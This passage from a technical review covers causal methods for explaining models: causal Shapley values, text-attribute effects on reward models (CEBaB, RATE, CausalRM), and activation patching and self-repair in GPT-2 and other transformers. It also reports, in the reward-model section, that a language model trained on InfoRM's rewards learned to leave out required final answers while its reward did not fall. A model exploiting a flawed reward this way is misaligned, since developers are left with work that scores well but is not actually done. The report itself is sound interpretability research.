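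### Attribution with a discovered graph

To compute causal Shapley values, someone must supply a causal graph, or at least a causal order. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses a discovery algorithm to find the graph instead. It calculates each feature's total causal effect on the prediction target from the strength of its direct edge and of its paths through other features. It estimates these strengths with an existing algorithm, IDA.

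IDA is designed for graphs in which the data don't determine the direction of some edges, and it estimates the effect for each possible direction. These estimates can differ considerably. Suppose a discovery algorithm had found all the right edges in the running example but not the direction of the edge between X1 and X2. The total effect of X1 on the output is 0 if X1 causes X2, and −1 if X2 causes X1. A single score would have to be one of these numbers or a combination of them. Even with the correct graph, a weight based on the total effect is zero for age, which would hide both of age's influences.

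Two methods from 2026 still require the analyst to provide the graph. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* is designed to credit each feature with its direct and indirect effects, but not with what it inherits from its causes. *Causal Integrated Gradients* extends Integrated Gradients to features that affect each other. In its main example, a few regulator genes control many others. The new method ranks the regulators first, while methods that don't use the graph give the highest scores to the controlled genes because these correlate directly with the output.

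The main practical advantage of *Causal Integrated Gradients* is speed. Causal Shapley values require sampling from the distribution of the missing features, but this method needs only a model that predicts each feature from its causes. On artificial data with known effects, it was more accurate than causal and conditional Shapley values and took minutes instead of hours. That comparison tested how well a method uses a correct causal graph, so it doesn't show what errors would result if an algorithm had to infer the graph from recorded data.

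### Is explanation the same as causal discovery?

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that explainable AI is "causality in disguise" and that the whole field should concentrate on finding the causal graph. Karimi holds that the true causal model of a system is the correct answer against which to check an explanation, whereas researchers often blame their disagreements on the lack of one.

He divides explanations into six questions: two about the data, two about how the model works and two about why it made a particular decision. He then offers two theorems, that anyone with the true causal model can answer all six questions and that anyone with a different one will get at least one wrong.

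The second theorem is weaker than it sounds because it follows almost immediately from its premises. Karimi defines a correct answer as the one the true causal model gives, and assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions. He describes the result as an ideal that researchers approximate but never reach, like the best possible classifier in statistics. Such an ideal can clarify what an explanation should aim for, but it does not show that pursuing the full causal model is the best use of effort.

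The answer also depends on whether the question is about the model's formula or about the world. For the formula, the relevant causal model is the computation itself, and a developer who has the code can inspect or alter every step. Karimi therefore counts research on the internal workings of neural networks as successful causal discovery, although the steps are too numerous for people to follow. Karimi's case is stronger for questions about the world, which a developer cannot answer from the code.

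Karimi acknowledges that this replaces one hard problem with another. Causal discovery depends on assumptions such as faithfulness, and the number of records it needs can grow exponentially with the number of variables. He recommends using approximate causal models that combine data with expert knowledge, and checking how much the explanation changes when the causal model changes slightly. He also accepts that correlation-based explanations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns or anomalies and does not plan to intervene.

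## Measuring which text attributes move language and reward models

Sentences are easy to rewrite, so analysts can study text models by editing the input and observing the output. Photographs are harder to edit this way, because changing the shape of a wing, for example, tends to change other things too. Analysts usually care about attributes of a whole text, such as its length, tone or correctness, rather than single words.

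Much of this work concerns reward models, which are language models that score another language model's answers during its training. That model learns to write whatever scores well, so developers want to know whether the reward model favours correct answers or merely long ones.

### Attributes that occur together

Thorough answers tend to be both long and correct, and careless ones tend to contain both typos and mistakes. Changing one attribute also tends to change others. To make an answer longer, a writer has to add something, which may be useful information, repetition or an error.

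The simplest measure of an attribute's influence is the naive estimate, the mean output for texts with the attribute minus the mean output for texts without it:

E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0]

Here R is the model's output and W is 1 if the text has the attribute. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define the causal effect instead as

E[ R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) ],

where X is the prompt and Y(1) and Y(0) are two versions of the answer that differ only in the attribute. The records contain at most one of the two versions.

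One of their tests shows how far the two measures can diverge. It uses film reviews, half of them positive and half long. Suppose a sentiment classifier outputs 1 for every positive review and 0 for every negative one, whatever the length. If 75% of the positive reviews and 25% of the negative ones are long, then 75% of the long reviews and 25% of the short ones are positive. The naive estimate of length's effect is then 0.5, although the true effect is zero. If all the positive reviews are long and all the negative ones are short, the naive estimate is 1.

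### Removing a concept from inside the model

Before language models could rewrite text well, researchers looked for ways to estimate such effects without edited texts. CausaLM, which Amir Feder and colleagues published in 2021, alters the model's internal representation of the text instead of the text itself:

1. Train the language model further, with a penalty if its representation of a text reveals the concept.
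2. Add a second task that preserves information about a related concept, which might be a confounder.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered representations and subtract the original classifier's output from the new one's.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) point out in *CEBaB* that this can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, not what would happen if a review criticised the food instead of praising it.

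The subtraction also compares two different classifiers. In the example with age and blood pressure, a model retrained without age gives blood pressure a weight of 1.5 instead of 2, so the difference between the two models' outputs reflects this change in weight as well as the loss of age.

### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

Researchers can use CEBaB, a set of edited restaurant reviews, to check estimates of how a text attribute affects a model's output. Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid people to change what each one said about the food, service, ambiance or noise without changing the rest. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Five people then labelled each aspect and gave the whole review one to five stars. The collection has 15,089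 texts, and 99% of the edits made the intended change, according to a majority of their labellers.

The edits give two kinds of effect, one on people's ratings and one on a classifier that predicts the ratings. For the language model BERT, trained as such a classifier, the average changes in stars were:

| Aspect changed from negative to positive | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
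| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, but service and ambiance affect BERT about 40% more than they affect people. An explanation of BERT should reproduce the effects in the right-hand column, even where they differ from the effects on people.

Each explanation method was tested on how well it predicted the change in BERT's five output probabilities after a particular edit, without access to the edited text. The table shows how far the predictions were from the actual changes, so lower is better.

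| Method | How it estimates the change | Overall error | Error in direction | Error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate counterfactual | Uses a different real review with the desired aspect labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Predicts BERT's output from the aspect labels, then changes one label | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | Deletes the directions in BERT's representation that reveal the aspect | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
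| Naive estimate | Compares average outputs | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | Removes the aspect by further training | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Measures the output's slope along a direction linked to the aspect | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Computes Shapley values for the aspects | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | Subtracts two random outputs | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Abraham and colleagues included the approximate counterfactual only as a simple baseline, yet it beat most of the published methods. However, S-Learner had the lowest overall error, and INLP predicted the direction of the change about as well as the approximate counterfactual did. CausaLM did worse than the naive estimate on all three measures, even though it controls for a confounder.

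The comparison is not entirely fair. The baseline and S-Learner use both the aspect the edit changes and its new value, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP don't use the direction of the change, such as whether criticism becomes praise or the reverse. CausaLM and INLP can only estimate the effect of removing an aspect, not of replacing one opinion with its opposite. The scores are therefore a better guide to which method to use for this task than to whether the ideas behind the others are sound.

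### Language models as editors

A year later, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, used ChatGPT to write the edits. They prompted it to change one aspect of a review while holding specified others fixed, then measured the difference between the classifier's outputs on the original and edited reviews. The method needs no access to the classifier's internals, and the same edits can be reused for any number of classifiers.

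They tested it on CEBaB with five sentiment models. Averaged over the models and the three kinds of error, the results were:

| Source of the comparison text | Error with one text | Average of ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Random review with the desired label for the changed aspect | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Approximate counterfactual, matched on all four aspects | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Their own matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
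| ChatGPT, instructions only | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| T5, a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Edited texts did far better than real reviews. T5 had an advantage because it learned from edits in the same collection, so it may have picked up the editors' habits as well as how to do the task. Even a perfect editor would probably not reach zero, because two people given the same review and the same goal write different edits. In CEBaB, the ratings of two such edits usually differ by at most one star.

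The right-hand column also shows that the error depends partly on noise. Ten random reviews did better on average than one review matched on all four aspects, even though random reviews don't remove confounding. A good score on CEBaB therefore doesn't prove that a method has separated the attributes.

Gat and colleagues built a second benchmark from tweets, in which the edits change the apparent age, sex or job of the writer. ChatGPT again did best, with an error of 0.39 against 0.59 for their matching method. But GPT-4 wrote the edits used as the correct answers. The two models come from the same company and may produce similar edits, so this result is weaker evidence than the one from human edits.

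They argue that a faithful explanation should at least rank concepts in the order of their true effects. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals do so in expectation, and that any method that relies only on the observed data can get the order wrong if there is a hidden confounder. The first result assumes that the model's expected output on the approximate text equals its expected output after a true intervention. An editor that corrects every typo but also changes the tone does not meet this condition.

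### Why RATE rewrites twice

GPT-4o does correct typos when asked to change something else, and Reber and colleagues designed RATE to deal with this. They demonstrate the problem with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, then asked GPT-4o to change the opening. One review received these scores from a reward model:

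| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel has an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2 points. The two rewrites differ in their opening, but neither has typos, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero. RATE compares the two rewrites of every text, subtracting the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it, and averages the differences.

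The argument for why the errors cancel divides a text into the attribute W, the properties Z that the rewriter never changes (such as the topic), and the properties ξ that it may change (such as spelling). It then makes two assumptions:

- The rewriter's changes to ξ follow the same distribution in both directions.
- The reward is a sum, A(W, Z) + B(ξ), so the effect of spelling does not depend on the attribute or the topic.

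The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

A(1, Z) + E[B(ξ)] − A(0, Z) − E[B(ξ)] = A(1, Z) − A(0, Z),

which is the causal effect. The rewriter doesn't have to make the same unwanted changes every time, as long as they have the same average effect on the reward in both directions.

If the reward is not a sum of separate contributions from each attribute, RATE measures an attribute's effect on text in the rewriter's style. Suppose a cheerful tone adds 1 point to a cleanly written answer and nothing to one full of typos, and half of the original answers are full of typos. The average effect on the originals is 0.5, but RATE's estimate is 1 because the rewriter fixes the typos, so RATE compares only clean answers.

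In the test with vowels, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the share of misspelled words rose, while RATE stayed near zero. In the test with film reviews of different lengths, the naive estimate rose steeply as length and sentiment became more correlated. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, and RATE hardly changed.

The correct answer in both tests is zero or close to it, so a method that always returned zero would also have passed. A third test made helpfulness, which should raise the reward, increasingly correlated with complexity. RATE's estimate of helpfulness's effect stayed positive and nearly constant, but nobody knows the true size of that effect. The tests are therefore stronger evidence that RATE resists correlations in the data than that it measures real effects accurately.

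### How much the correction changes

Reber and colleagues then applied both estimates to several leading reward models. The naive estimate was much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. They suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. The company NCSOFT built one of the models to reduce several biases of an earlier one, including its preference for length. By RATE's estimate, the improvement was smaller than it had appeared, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

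Eight randomly chosen answers that they print, with scores from a reward model called ArmoRM, show where such a gap can come from. The answers are to questions from a forum that asks for simple explanations, and most score between 0.08 and 0.17. The printed scores imply the following effects of length:

| Estimate | Effect of a longer answer |
|---|---|
| Naive | +0.014 |
| One rewrite | +0.019 |
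| RATE | +0.002 |

Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect. Lengthening the four short answers raised their reward by 0.029 on average, and shortening them again lowered it by only 0.004. Most of the gain therefore came from GPT-4o's rewriting rather than the added length. In one case, GPT-4o turned a cramped paragraph about computer drives into a list and kept the list when it shortened the answer again.

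### Changes that a second rewrite cannot cancel

Rewriting twice removes the influence of changes that persist, such as corrected spelling, but not of changes that the second rewrite reverses along with the attribute. In one printed example, GPT-4o made a positive answer negative by turning a list of what a criminal justice degree enables a person to do into a list of what it leaves them unable to do. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o restored the positive tone. RATE attributes the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites to sentiment, but the negative version is also wrong about the degree.

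The second rewrite also cannot recover information that the first one deletes. One original answer summarised the treatment options for anxiety and scored 0.164. GPT-4o's unhelpful version was "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. When asked to make this helpful again, GPT-4o requested more details, and that reply scored 0.040. RATE compares the last two scores, so it counts this example as slight evidence that helpfulness lowers the reward. Such failures lower its estimate for helpfulness, so they may account for part of the gap between the naive and corrected figures.

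Sometimes an attribute does not apply to a text. For example, a neutral question about folding clothes has no sentiment to reverse, and two rewrites turned it into a question about folding them "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading samples, and they use only datasets in which the attribute makes sense. They acknowledge that the quality of a rewrite is a matter of judgement.

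They also compare the rewards of the original texts with those of the twice-rewritten texts. A difference shows that something other than the attribute has changed. But finding no difference proves little, because the answer about criminal justice returned to almost exactly its original score.

### Testing a reward model built to ignore style

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to build a reward model that responds only to what matters in an answer. Their model, CausalRM, splits its representation of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from the first alone. During training, a separate predictor is trained to predict from the second part which of two answers people preferred, and CausalRM learns to remove from that part any information that helps the predictor.

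This procedure does not by itself separate causes from correlations. If the answers people prefer often contain a certain phrase, the phrase predicts their preferences, so encoding it in the part that determines the reward can lower the training loss. Limiting how much information that part can hold counteracts this, but the limit may not exclude the spurious information. Yang and colleagues prove that the split is recoverable under certain conditions, but acknowledge that recovering causes from preference data alone remains an open problem. The evidence that CausalRM ignores style must therefore come from tests of its behaviour.

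The length test groups the preferred solutions to mathematical problems by length and compares the groups' average rewards. CausalRM's averages had a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.09 and 0.12 for two methods designed specifically to remove length bias. However, like the naive estimate, this test compares answers to different problems. Long solutions often belong to hard problems, so if a model favoured length but gave lower rewards on hard problems, the two effects could cancel and leave the averages flat.

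Their second test is a real intervention because it adds a phrase to the answers. In the training data, they put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to both kinds of answer with 30% probability, so it no longer indicated which was better. The table shows how often each model picked the answer people preferred, on test data similar to the training data.

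| Reward model | Trained and tested without the phrase | Trained and tested with it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| GoalRM | 71.1% | 62.2% |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% |

If each answer in the test received the phrase independently, exactly one of the two answers had it in 42% of pairs, and in half of those it was the worse answer. A model that always chose the answer with the phrase in those pairs, and was right 70.6% of the time in the rest, would score 21 + 0.58 × 70.6 = 62%. The standard model scored slightly lower, so it seems to have chosen the answer with the phrase in nearly every pair where only one answer had it. CausalRM was barely affected. The phrase doesn't flatter anyone or agree with them, so although Yang and colleagues call this a test of sycophancy, the result is better evidence of resistance to stock phrases.

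In the third test, Yang and colleagues changed the final answer in solutions to mathematical problems, an edit that should affect the reward. They found that CausalRM's reward shifted more, and more consistently, than that of the other models. This test complements the other two because a model that gave every answer the same reward would be completely unaffected by length and stock phrases. But the edit leaves the working unchanged, so the new answer also contradicts the steps that lead to it. A reward model could detect this contradiction without being able to identify the correct answer.

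A reward model's sensitivity on existing answers is also an imperfect guide to how it will change a language model trained on its rewards. InfoRM picked the better mathematical solution in 66.1% of pairs, nearly as often as the standard reward model (67.9%). But a language model that solved 66.9% of the problems before training solved only 48.0% after training on InfoRM's rewards, compared with 67.8% after training on the standard model's rewards. The language model trained on InfoRM's rewards had started to leave out the final answer in the required format, and InfoRM's predicted rewards did not fall accordingly. A test on recorded answers could easily miss this weakness, because such incomplete solutions became common only during training. Another approach is to attribute a reward to components inside the reward model, which does not require choosing the attributes beforehand.

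### Should effects through other attributes count?

RATE defines an attribute's effect with everything else held fixed, so it is a direct effect. For length, this is roughly the effect of padding, which a developer needs to know to tell whether a reward model favours wordiness. But a language model that learns to write longer answers may also include more information, and the total effect of length on its rewards would include the benefit of that information.

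For some attributes, it hardly makes sense to hold everything else fixed. Reber and colleagues mention an instruction to make an answer more helpful by adding relevant information or clarification. An editor who followed it without making the answer longer would have to cut something else. The wording of the instruction therefore determines which other changes count as part of the attribute, so two analysts who both study "helpfulness" may be measuring different effects.

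Gat and colleagues show how to prompt GPT-4 for text edits that measure either the direct or the total effect of a feature. In their example, a patient writes to an online doctor about a severe cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste, and a classifier suggests a diagnosis. Coughing can cause a sore throat, so the sore throat is a mediator. To measure the direct effect of the cough, they told GPT-4 to make the cough milder and keep the other two symptoms fixed. To measure the total effect, they told it to make the same change but keep only the loss of taste fixed, and mentioned that a cough could affect the throat.

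GPT-4 followed the first instruction well. In response to the second, it left the sore throat largely unchanged in one version and made it milder in another. Both are plausible for an individual patient, but the average is correct only if the throat improves in the right proportion of versions. If a milder cough would cure the sore throat in half of such patients, but GPT-4 removes the sore throat from only one version in ten, the estimate will miss most of the indirect effect. Gat and colleagues suggest weighting the versions to correct the proportion, which requires data from patients on how often a milder cough relieves a sore throat.

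## Components inside a network that mediate or offset one another

Editing a text shows how one of its attributes affects a model's output, but not which parts of the network produce the effect. To find those parts, researchers treat the network's components as features and estimate how much each contributes. Every component between the input and the output is a mediator, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. Components can therefore act through one another or cancel one another's effects, as age and blood pressure can.

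Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and an MLP, a small network that processes each word separately. Every component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. After the last layer, the model turns this total into a score, called a logit, for each possible next word.

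A component has a direct effect, through what it adds to the total, and an indirect effect, through later components that respond to it. Hidden causes are not a problem because the analyst knows every arrow in the network's causal graph and can change any component. The hard part is deciding which effect to measure.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces one component's activity on an input with its activity on another input. The analyst chooses a clean prompt, a, and a corrupted prompt, a′, that lacks the information of interest. Let Y(a, M(a′)) be the output on the clean prompt when component M has its activity from the corrupted one. There are two versions:

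- Noising puts corrupted activity into the clean run. The effect is Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).
- Denoising puts clean activity into the corrupted run. The effect is Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).

With the corrupted prompt as the reference, the denoising effect is what Pearl calls the natural indirect effect. Most studies of component importance measure the noising effect. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that it also contains an interaction with the rest of the network. Subtracting one effect from the other gives

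noising − denoising = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′).

This difference measures how much M's effect depends on whether the rest of the network is also processing the clean prompt. In a transformer, the residual stream always carries some information past M, so M's output can interact with the information that bypasses it.

Suppose that the output is 1 or 0, and that the clean information can reach it through M and through a route around M. The output might require both routes, or either might be enough:

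| Circuit | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes needed | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Either route enough | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Pearl's patient, who recovers only with both the drug and aspirin, is an example of the top row. In the bottom row, noising misses a component that would be sufficient on its own.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the later computation is linear. Otherwise, the interaction can be larger the more curved that computation is and the further the change of prompt moves M and the rest of the network. Paths can still oppose each other when the interaction is zero. The running example is linear, for instance, and the influences of age cancel in it.

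### How far the two versions disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. Given a prompt such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Anna". The corrupted prompts used different names and repeated none of them. They measured the output as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts.

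Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads by removing heads in groups as well as one at a time. Five of those heads show how much the choice of version matters (L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9):

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name to the output | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Copies the right name to the output | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
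| L8H6 | Steers the copying heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| L10H7 | Works against the right name | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

L9H6 ranks second of the 144 heads under denoising but 142nd under noising, among the most harmful. L8H6 ranks first under noising but 133rd under denoising. L8H6's signal is of little use in a corrupted run, where no name is repeated. An analyst who relied on either ranking alone would miss important parts of the circuit.

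How much noising and denoising disagree depends on the choice of prompts. When the corrupted prompts only swapped the two names, the rank correlation between the noising and denoising effects was 0.92, compared with 0.51 in the main experiment. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, the main type of prompt gave a correlation of 0.15. Using nearly identical prompts therefore reduces the interaction, but it also hides components. With swapped names, noising would rank none of the four heads of L5H5's type in the top 26.

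Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, where the right answer is known. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was practically zero for every component. A method can therefore pass these tests without having to handle the interactions that arise in trained models.

### Removing several components at once

The effects of removing components separately do not necessarily add up to the effect of removing them together. In one task, GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed MLPs by replacing their outputs with averages from corrupted prompts. Removing MLP1 lowered the score by 0.374 and removing MLP2 lowered it by 0.517, for a total of 0.891. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more, because each MLP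 partly compensates for the other's removal.

MLP0 and MLP1 had an interaction of the opposite sign, −0.286, as one would expect in a chain where MLP1 uses MLP0's output. Removing MLP0 leaves MLP1 with less useful input, so removing MLP1 as well has less effect.

In the task with names, removing the 26 circuit heads lowered the score by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. No single number can describe the contribution of the other 118 heads, because they raised the score by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 when it was removed.

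### Self-repair

Removing a component can understate its role if later components compensate for the loss. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 that do this, called backup heads. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this compensation across a larger, 7-billion-parameter model in *The Hydra Effect*. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced each attention layer's output with its output on other prompts.

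They expected the loss to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, because later components would work less well too. For most layers, it was smaller. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the loss. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model had been trained without it.

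Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single heads in several families of models, using ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

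Possibly 30% of the repair came from the model dividing the running total by a measure of its size before computing the logits, which involves no other head or MLP. Removing a head that agrees with the rest makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions end up larger. In the task with names, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to two heads, L10H7 and L11H10. These heads lower the score of a word the model is already predicting, so they suppress less once the copying heads are removed.

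### Backup or counterweight?

This last mechanism suggests that some self-repair is not a response to damage at all. Suppose that a component adds 0.5 to a logit, and that removing it lowers the logit by 0.2. A backup might switch on after the removal and add 0.3. Alternatively, a counterweight might have been subtracting 0.3 all along in response to the component, and stop when the component is gone. Other changes tell the two apart:

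| Change | Logit, with a backup | Logit, with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the component | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Halve the component | −0.25 | −0.1 |
| Remove both | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Remove only the backup or counterweight | 0 | +0.3 |

The second row assumes that the backup stays off until the component is completely gone, and that the counterweight responds in proportion to the component. With a counterweight, the component has opposing direct and indirect effects, like age in the running example, and removing it correctly measures its total effect. Removing a component that has a backup hides what the component was doing.

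Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran a graded test on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. Ahmad et al. changed these neurons' values in steps, from their values on one statement to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how the contributions of 81 later units changed.

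Of these units, 68 responded reliably and roughly in proportion to the change. Of those, 52 acted against the neurons' signal and 16 acted with it. Straight lines fitted to the units' contributions at three steps predicted their contributions at two intermediate steps, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. A backup that switched on at some threshold would have produced a bend in the response.

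This is good evidence for counterweights in this task, but it covers only one kind of question and one word of output. The team also chose the units because their weights linked them to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. Backup components also seem to exist. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one head's noising effect in GPT-2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the copying heads were removed.

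Components also often oppose each other in an intact network. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the running total. In five of seven model families, the contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exactly opposite ones. In one model, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%, so it results from training and not from the architecture alone. GPT-2 does not show the pattern, but its heads do show self-repair, so the pattern cannot fully explain self-repair.

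Compensation also occurs in vision models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared the effect of removing a block of layers with the effect of disturbances that were the same size but unrelated to what the block had computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance.

### A circuit that leaves out a cancelling pair

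Researchers often test a proposed circuit by removing everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same. Suppose that a model computes

output = A + B − C,

and that A, B and C all equal the same quantity, s, on every input. The full output is s, and a circuit that contains only A also gives s. It passes even if the researcher compares the outputs input by input. A also looks necessary, because removing it takes the output to B − C = 0.

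The circuit nevertheless omits two components that affect the output. Removing B changes the output to 0, and removing C changes it to 2s. If some new kind of input left C inactive, the model would output 2s while the circuit predicted s. The test also cannot show that A is the right component to keep, because a circuit containing only B passes too.

Removing the omitted components one at a time would expose the pair in this example, but in real networks, individual effects don't reliably show which components cancel. Removing both L8H6 and L10H7 in GPT-2 lowers the score by about 0.6, even though their individual noising effects, +1.214 and −1.249, sum to almost zero. The difference comes from an interaction of +0.630 between the two heads, as L10H7 lowers the score more when L8H6 is active.

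### Scores from recorded activity in reward models

Patching every component is slow, so analysts often use scores computed from a single recorded run. This is easy in reward models because the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final running total, so it splits exactly into one contribution per component. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compares the sizes of these contributions with the effects of swapping each component's activity between a preferred answer and a rejected one.

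The mean rank correlation was −0.26 for one reward model, Skywork, and −0.03 for another, ArmoRM. Each mean is based on only three pairs of answers, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. The three correlations ranged from −0.45 to −0.07 for Skywork and from −0.28 to +0.13 for ArmoRM. The roughly 695 pairs per model mentioned in the paper's abstract were used in other analyses. Each correlation covers 64 components, but measuring more components on the same pair of answers doesn't show how the result would vary with other answers.

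Contributions and swapping should disagree somewhat, because a contribution measures a direct effect while swapping measures a total effect. An early layer adds little to the reward directly, but every later layer depends on it. On the helpfulness pair for Skywork, the last MLP made the largest contribution, 5.6, while swapping the first MLP changed the reward most, by 30.3.

Nadaf attributes the small effects of swapping late MLPs to parallel paths that compensate. This cannot explain the small effect for the last MLP, since only the final normalisation and the weighted sum come after it. Perhaps the last MLP contributes about as much to the rejected answer as to the preferred one, in which case swapping it would change little.

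The first MLP's effect of 30.3 is also suspiciously large, since preferred and rejected answers in the helpfulness set differ in reward by only 6.4 on average. The swap may have put the network into a state that neither answer would produce. The comparison shows that the two measures can disagree badly, but not that the intervention better explains how the model normally works.

### SHAP scores for learned features

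A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers analyse features learned by a sparse autoencoder instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP can identify which of these features matter.

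They used sentences from film reviews and an autoencoder with 32,768 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small. They trained two classifiers on these features, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict whether a review was positive, and computed SHAP scores for the classifiers' outputs. They then intervened on GPT-2 itself by setting a feature to zero (ablation) or increasing it (steering), and measured the change in the difference between the logits of "wonderful" and "awful".

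These are the rank correlations between the scores and steering effects for 116 features. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correcting for multiple tests.

| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Weight, linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| SHAP, neural network | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, neural network | 0.28* | −0.05 |

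SHAP therefore indicated only weakly which features mattered, and did not indicate the direction of their effects. For the neural network, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much more than with the interventions. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

The way the scores were averaged explains SHAP's failure on direction more simply than a general weakness of the method does. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the signed scores over 2,000 sentences. For the linear classifier, a feature's averaged score equals its weight times the difference between the feature's average value in those sentences and in 100 reference sentences from the same collection. The expected difference is zero, so the sign of the averaged score is mostly sampling error. The weight avoids this problem, and it predicted the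 direction best.

Scores for individual sentences avoid that averaging, and they matched the direction of ablation's effects somewhat better. Among the features active in a sentence, the correlation between these scores and the signed effects of ablation was still only 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP distinguished the changed features from the others with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, the score was 0.52. They suggest this is because a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The score may also be low because a feature that responded to the deleted word is no longer active in the edited sentence, which leaves SHAP little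 to score.

The study also compares explanations of one system with interventions on another. It used SHAP to explain classifiers trained to predict sentiment, while the interventions changed GPT-2's choice between two words. A feature can be a good sign of sentiment without GPT-2 using it for that choice, so even a perfect explanation of the classifier could fail to match the intervention results. The results come from a single model, layer and task.

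### How much an intervention removes

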